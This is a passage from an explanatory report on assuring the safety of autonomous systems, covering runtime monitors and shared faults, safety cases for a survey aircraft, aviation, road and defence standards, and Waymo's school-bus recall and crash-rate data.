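Engineers can also test a primary controller and its monitor separately. As calculated earlier, a controller that makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours can meet the aviation standard if its monitor misses only one error in a million. About 3,000 hours without an error would support the controller's figure, and 3 million injected errors without a miss would support the monitor's. At ten injected errors per second, the monitor's test would take about three and a half days.

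Civil aviation already uses a similar division. Fenn and colleagues describe how a simple monitor can meet the strictest development requirements while the complex function it supervises meets less strict ones. They caution that there is no broadly accepted way to determine the failure rate of a machine-learning component. The calculation also assumes that whatever causes an error in the complex function does not affect the monitor.

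### Faults that disable the safeguard as well

Suppose errors occur at a rate λ, a share s of them also disable the monitor, and the monitor misses a share m of the rest. If recovery always works once the monitor detects an error, then:

rate of harm = λ × (s + (1 − s) × m)

The table uses one error per 1,000 hours and compares a monitor that never shares a fault with one that 1% of errors disable:

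| Errors the monitor misses when it is working | Hours between harmful events, no shared faults | Hours between harmful events, 1% shared faults |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,200 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 50,300 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 91,000 |
| One in a million | 1 billion | 99,990 |
| None | No harmful events | 100,000 |

If the monitor shares 1% of the system's faults, harm cannot fall below one event per 100,000 hours, however good the monitor is otherwise. Cutting the monitor's miss rate from 0.1% to one in a million would reduce harm very little, although a test of the monitor alone would show a thousandfold improvement.

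A system that makes one error per 1,000 hours can limit harmful events to one per billion hours only if no more than one in a million of its errors disables the monitor. Showing this by observation would take about 3 million natural errors without a shared fault, or 3 billion hours of testing, which is as much as dividing the system was supposed to avoid. Injected errors cannot replace natural ones here because engineers choose which faults to inject, so these tests do not show how often shared faults arise naturally.

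Butler and Finelli make the same argument about running several versions of a program and using the majority output. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a million and process one input per second. If they fail independently, at least two of them fail together about once every 93 million hours. If they always fail on the same inputs, the system fails every 280 hours.

In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test inputs. The versions failed on about 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem, even when they work separately.

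People can share faults with machines in a similar way. A remote operator who sees the road only through the car's own cameras cannot correct an error caused by mud on the lens. If 10% of the car's errors come from images that would also mislead the operator, the team will cause harm at least once every 10,000 hours in this example, however careful the operator is. Giving the operator a separate camera would probably help more than further training.

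Engineers can make shared faults rarer by giving the safeguard its own sensors, power supply and processor. They can also disable each remaining shared part during a test and see which functions stop. Neither measure can establish a figure as low as one in a million, so a claim of one harmful event per billion hours has to rest partly on an argument about the design. A regulator must judge that argument.

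## Safety cases, rules and evidence from service

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write one because a regulator needs to see how the test results, proofs and design choices together support that claim. The same aircraft can have a good safety case for flying over a desert but none for flying over a town.

### A safety case for one aircraft

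Suppose a company wants to fly an uncrewed survey aircraft inside a marked area. A learned planner steers it. A runtime monitor checks the planner's commands and turns the aircraft back before it reaches the boundary, and an operator on the ground can cut the engine. The company's main claim is that, in daylight and light wind, the aircraft will leave the area no more than once per 100,000 flight hours. It divides this into smaller claims that evidence can support:

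| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The planner gives a dangerous command about once per 100 hours | 30 such commands in 3,000 hours of test flights | All the flights took place in summer |
| The monitor misses at most one dangerous command in 10,000 | 30,000 injected errors and no misses | Engineers chose the errors |
| The turn keeps the aircraft inside the area | A million simulated turns and 50 real ones | The strongest gusts occurred only in simulation |
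| The planner and the monitor do not fail together | Separate processors and power supplies | Both use the same satellite-navigation receiver |
| The operator can cut the engine within ten seconds of an alert | 40 successful drills | The operators knew that these were drills |

The first two claims imply that a dangerous command gets past the monitor about once per million hours, which is ten times better than the target. That margin could disappear because the planner and monitor share a receiver. If the receiver reports a position 2 km too far from the boundary, the planner may steer towards the boundary while the monitor calculates that there is plenty of room.

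To meet the target, no more than one dangerous command in 1,000 may get through for any reason. The monitor's misses use a tenth of that allowance, so receiver faults may cause at most about one dangerous command in 1,100. The company has no evidence that the rate is that low. The operator is not much help either, because the operator's map shows the position from the same receiver. Even without that problem, 40 successful drills would not rule out a 7% failure rate for the operator.

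### Covering a gap until evidence arrives

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Managing assurance deficits* lists four ways to deal with missing knowledge of this kind. A developer can change the design, restrict how people use the system, gather more information or accept the risk.

Gathering information would take far too long. The company would need to see about 3,300 dangerous commands, none of them due to the receiver. If one occurs every 100 flight hours, ten aircraft that each fly 1,000 hours a year would need 33 years to produce that many. A second navigation source that works differently, such as a camera that matches the ground to a map, would be better, but it might take a year to build and test, and the company wants to fly now.

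An operating restriction can cover the gap in the meantime. Suppose one in 50 departures from the area would injure somebody if the area bordered a suburb, but only one in 5,000 if it bordered empty farmland. Suppose also, pessimistically, that receiver faults cause one dangerous command in 100. The aircraft would then leave its area about once per 9,900 hours, ten times as often as the original target allows. Beside farmland, this would injure somebody about once per 50 million hours, compared with once per 5 million hours for an aircraft that met the target beside a suburb. The restricted flights would therefore be safer, even though nobody knows how often the receiver fails.

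The restriction has to match the gap. A rule against flying at night would look cautious but do nothing about a faulty receiver.

The company can ease the restriction as flights supply evidence, the incremental approach that the Centre for Assuring Autonomy recommends. Once the second navigation source is on board, the company can log every disagreement between the two sources. Most will be small and harmless, but they will occur far more often than dangerous commands, so the company will learn about receiver faults much sooner than by waiting for a dangerous command.

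### Why somebody else should check the argument

The people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after decades of flying.

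A safety case can therefore do harm if it gives an assumption official status. The last column of the table above is probably the most useful, and an independent reviewer should try to add to it.

### Which documents apply in late 2026

No single standard covers human-autonomy teams. These are the main documents for aircraft, road vehicles and weapons:

| Field | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
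| Aviation | ASTM F3269, on runtime assurance | Published, with a 2021 edition; voluntary unless a regulator accepts it as a way to meet its rules |
| Aviation | SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324, on machine learning | In development |
| Aviation | EASA concept paper on machine learning | Guidance, second issue 2024; EASA proposed more formal provisions in November 2025 |
| Aviation | FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | A 2024 plan that sets no requirements |
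| Roads | UL 4600, on safety cases for autonomous products | Published, with a third edition in 2023; voluntary |
| Roads | ISO 21448, on hazards without a fault | Published in 2022; voluntary |
| Roads | UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | In force since 2021 in countries that apply it |
| Roads | UN regulation on automated driving systems | A working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it on for a vote planned for June |
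| Defence | MIL-STD-882E, on system safety | US standard from 2012, amended in 2023 |
| Defence | DoD Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons | US policy, revised in 2023 |
| Defence | JSP 936, on dependable AI | UK defence policy since November 2024 |

Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, describe the SAE and EUROCAE standard as still in development and the regulators' documents as concept papers and roadmaps. They argue that aviation, space and nuclear guidance nevertheless converges on one pattern, in which an independent monitor checks a learned component against hard limits and a person can override it. Their company sells software built on this pattern, and their abstract overstates the case by saying that guidance "now requires" it, since concept papers and roadmaps are not binding. But the convergence is real, and the pattern matches runtime assurance designs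 already used in flight.

### What the documents demand

Nearly all of these documents start with limits on operation. EASA's paper calls for developers to define the conditions in which a learned component may operate and to monitor whether it is still within them. UL 4600 calls for much the same in a road vehicle's safety case. UN Regulation 157 sets the limits itself. It covers roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic, and since 2023 it has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h. Directive 3000.09 calls for a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

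ISO 21448 addresses the danger that a system may hurt someone even when it does exactly what its designers specified. For example, glare can hide a pedestrian from a camera that is working properly. Developers who follow the standard look for such conditions, and for foreseeable misuse of the system, both before and after release.

ASTM F3269 is the most specific about monitoring and fallback. It describes an architecture like Simplex and allows less rigour for the primary controller if the monitor, switch and backup controllers have the rigour the hazard requires.

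MIL-STD-882E gives less credit for a safeguard. It rates software by how much control the software has and how bad the result of a failure could be. The rating determines how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the software. An independent safeguard with time to act lowers the rating if the worst result is severe but not catastrophic. If people could die, a single safeguard does not lower the rating, but redundant safeguards for every hazard do. This is sensible because a shared fault can disable a single safeguard along with the software.

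The same standard ranks the ways of reducing a risk. Engineers should first try to remove the hazard, then change the design to reduce it, then add safety devices, then warnings, and only then rely on procedures and training. A plan that depends on an alert operator falls into this last, least preferred category.

UN Regulation 157 relies on the driver to take over when the car requests it, but does not assume that they will. After the request, the car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds, then begin a manoeuvre to stop safely if the driver has not responded. Ten seconds was long enough for most drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study, and the stop protects those who need longer.

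The documents differ most on human control. EASA's paper covers software that assists people or works with them, and leaves more independent software for later. The FAA roadmap warns against treating AI as a person who can bear responsibility. The agency applied this principle to its first use of AI, an airspace management system introduced in September 2026. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, air traffic controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

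Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgement by deciding where and when to switch on a weapon that then picks its own targets, although people often misread the directive as requiring a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts from these reviews some weapons that people supervise, including those that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, because an incoming missile leaves people little time to do more than supervise. Patriot was doing a job close to this in 2003, so the exemption covers a kind of system known to have killed friendly crews.

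JSP 936 doesn't set a level of human control either. It makes named senior officers answerable for the responsible use of AI, and people in each programme have to decide what human involvement its use of AI needs.

International rules may eventually narrow these choices. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that governments agreed on November 21, 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

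The most important difference may be who accepts the risk, and when. An aviation regulator approves an aircraft before passengers fly in it, while armed forces accept their own weapons. Countries that apply the UN rules approve a type of car before anyone sells it, but in the United States, companies certify their own vehicles and the federal regulator mostly acts after something goes wrong.

### What is different in military use

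Test results can understate the risk from a fault when an enemy is trying to exploit it. A fault that random inputs trigger once in a million times is rare on a road, but an enemy who discovers the right input can trigger it every time. For example, the survey company could reasonably study natural receiver faults, but a military operator of the same aircraft has to expect somebody to deliberately transmit false navigation signals near the boundary.

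Secrecy also weakens the argument, because fewer people can check it, and it stops one programme from learning about another's failures. Armed forces have a good reason for secrecy, since a safety case shows exactly when a monitor will take over, and an enemy could use this to force an aircraft into a predictable turn. They can still reduce the problem by giving cleared reviewers from outside the programme full access.

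Commanders accept risk on behalf of other people. Under MIL-STD-882E and the policy around it, a more serious risk needs the approval of a more senior official. The UK set up a similar chain of "duty holders" after the Nimrod review. These approvals make someone accountable, but the people in danger may be junior soldiers who cannot refuse or civilians whom nobody consulted. A robotaxi company also exposes pedestrians to risk without their consent, but an outside regulator can stop its service.

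Waiting for better evidence can also lead to deaths. Suppose navy divers suffer one serious injury per 1,000 mine-clearing jobs, and a robot has completed 6,000 realistic trials without hurting anyone. The robot's rate of serious injuries is then probably below 1 in 2,000. That rate would be far too high for commercial aviation, but it is half the divers' rate, and a commander who keeps sending divers until the robot reaches one in a million will injure people unnecessarily. The comparison is fair only if it includes everyone at risk. If the robot endangers a passing fishing boat, it moves risk from volunteers to strangers, and a commander should not count that as a simple gain.

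### Proposals for accepting human-machine teams

*Beyond Human Error*, a project summary from CRUSER, a robotics research consortium at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues that methods such as MIL-STD-882E are inadequate for human-machine teams. It also argues that no method links the properties people want from a whole system to requirements that engineers can formally verify. It predicts that commanders will avoid even capable systems if they remain responsible for behaviour they cannot trust. The project aims to contribute to a successor standard, MIL-STD-882F, and to guidance for approvals under Directive 3000.09.

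This is a problem statement for a research project, so it gives little evidence. Its claim about missing methods is too strong if taken literally, because Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved properties of a pilot and a software copilot. But they had to assume that the pilot always answers a warning, so the claim is about right for the human part of the team.

Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* (2024), propose a new kind of approval for the UK's armed forces. In the Royal Navy, equipment authorities currently establish that a machine is safe to operate, and separate training authorities establish that people can operate it safely. Similarly, a British car must pass an inspection and its driver must pass a test. Software that makes its own decisions fits neither process, because equipment authorities cannot predict its behaviour in the usual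 way and training authorities do not know how to examine training data.

Spayne and colleagues therefore add a third category, "safe to operate itself safely". Before buying a system, the navy would map everything the system will interact with, assess the risks and ask whether the job needs autonomy at all. A system that passes would get only interim accreditation for a particular environment. People would monitor it in service, update the assessment with what they learn and grant full accreditation after a long record of good performance. They could withdraw accreditation at any time.

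Interim accreditation is effectively an operating restriction, and it's a good idea for the same reason. It's harder to decide how long a good record must be, because after 1,000 missions without harm, the chance of harm per mission could still be 0.3%. The comparison with human drivers doesn't hold here either. A short driving test works for people because they share common sense that the examiner never checks, but software can pass the same test and then fail at something no human would get wrong.

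The proposal drew on twenty interviews in defence and industry, in which most interviewees confused automated systems with autonomous ones. The model was still being validated through further interviews when the paper appeared, so there is no evidence yet that it would identify an unsafe system. Spayne and colleagues concluded that routinely buying systems meant to be autonomous was not viable at the time. The US tests of uncrewed fighters in 2026 make that conclusion look rather pessimistic, though a successful test flight does not show that a system is close to being accepted into service.

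### The school-bus recall

A safety case describes a system at one moment, but afterwards developers change the software, new kinds of vehicle and roadworks appear, and operators find shortcuts. A large fleet also meets rare situations that no test included. Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how a change to one part of the software can break behaviour elsewhere.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, explains the fault. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. It had caused no known problem of this kind until a software release on August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car then drove past the flashing lights and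 the stop arm to get out of the way.

Neither feature was unreasonable by itself. Separate tests could have shown that the prediction software made better predictions and that the priority feature made cars give buses room. Only a test of the whole car at a school bus would have revealed the problem.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of the fleet receives the August release |
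| September 22 | Waymo's monitoring records the first known event |
| October | Engineers find the cause |
| October 30 | A company committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule |
| November 5–17 | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall |
| January 12, 2026 | A car passes a loading bus in Austin after a remote agent's wrong answer |
| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

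Every car already had the new software when Waymo filed the recall. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14, and of no collisions.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Austin's school district disagreed. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes a November 20 memo in which the district's lawyer counted five violations since a November 5 letter from Waymo. These five were weak evidence against the update, because some of the cars may not have received it yet. But the district's total reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News, and violations continued well after every car had the update.

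NHTSA opened its query because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. The query covers cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system (International Business Times, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*, 2026), which make up nearly three-quarters of the vehicles the company owns (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents. It could then press for a new or wider recall, but opening the query does not mean it has found that the fix failed. The later incidents may have had more than one cause. The original fault was in the software's priorities, while the January incident in Austin involved a person's mistake, which no change to those priorities would have prevented.

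Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If this is complete, it supports Waymo's claim of improvement. Excluding the summer holidays, there were roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November. At the earlier rate of 12 citations in seven weeks, Waymo would have received about 34 in that time.

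Zero citations in 20 weeks would still be compatible with a rate of about one every seven weeks, or five in a school year. Claims Journal links to reports that Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars, which could raise those five citations to 25. Citations are also likely to undercount incidents, because somebody has to record each violation and act on it. Bot Mutiny notes that the total number of incidents is confidential in NHTSA's summary, so outsiders cannot compare citations with incidents.

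Waymo's reply and NHTSA's concern can both be right. The cars may behave well now because of changes made after the recall. If so, the November 2025 fix was inadequate and Waymo was too confident in it. Before announcing that a fix has worked, a developer should state how many encounters without a violation would show this.

### What Waymo's crash rates show

Waymo's strongest evidence from service concerns crashes. In September 2026, Waymo published results for more than 270 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco:

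| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% |

The company says the first figure amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes. This implies about 185 such crashes, compared with the about 1,026 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

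Waymo counts its own crashes using reports that federal rules require it to file. For human drivers, it uses police records and official estimates of distance driven in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. The results include crashes regardless of fault. Other researchers can download the data and repeat the calculation, and journals have published peer-reviewed studies that apply versions of the method to fewer miles.

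One adjustment favours Waymo. People do not report all their crashes to the police, so the company assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers and raises the human rate by almost half. This is reasonable, and without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 73%.

The figure for serious crashes depends on very few events. At the end of 2025, after 171 million miles, Waymo's cars had been in about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with an expected 38. Given chance variation alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 77% to 98%. Deaths are even rarer, and at the US average of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, 270 million miles of human driving would result in only about three deaths.

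The human rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This is the right comparison for measuring the effect of Waymo's cars on today's roads, but it does not show that the cars drive better than a careful, sober person. Waymo also lacks the data to adjust for time of day. Quartz (2026) mentions analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, so the rates may not carry over to other places.

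A separate comparison, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), partly avoids relying on the company's mileage by examining the mix of crash types in the federal reports of every company that files them. It cannot give a crash rate, but it finds that intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up smaller shares of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. This fits Waymo's results, in which those two types fell the most. At the end of 2025, Waymo's injury crashes at intersections were down 96%, while its rear-end injury crashes were down only 44%.

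The most serious limitation for a safety case is that Waymo pools the results from all of its software releases. If a bad release doubled the rate of injury crashes during the last 10 million of the 270 million miles, there would be about seven extra crashes, and the overall reduction would fall from 82% to 81%, which nobody would notice. The school-bus fault would not have shown up at all, because it caused no collisions. The comparison counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo car, so it also leaves out cases where a Waymo car blocks an ambulance. Waymo itself uses a safety case to decide whether a new release is safe enough, and treats the crash rates only as a check afterwards.

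The crash rates help in weighing the demand by the Austin school district's lawyer that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Suppose the cars would otherwise have driven 10,000 miles in those hours on each of 180 school days, or 1.8 million miles in all. In Austin, Waymo's rate at the end of 2025 was 0.65 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.34 for human drivers. At those rates, if people had driven all of those miles instead, there would have been about five more injury crashes in a school year.

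That is a serious argument against a long suspension, although some passengers would have walked or taken a bus. It is much weaker against a short suspension, or against a rule that only kept the cars off streets with school bus stops around the scheduled pick-up times. The district knows where and when its buses stop, so Waymo could have applied such a rule while it collected evidence that the fix worked.
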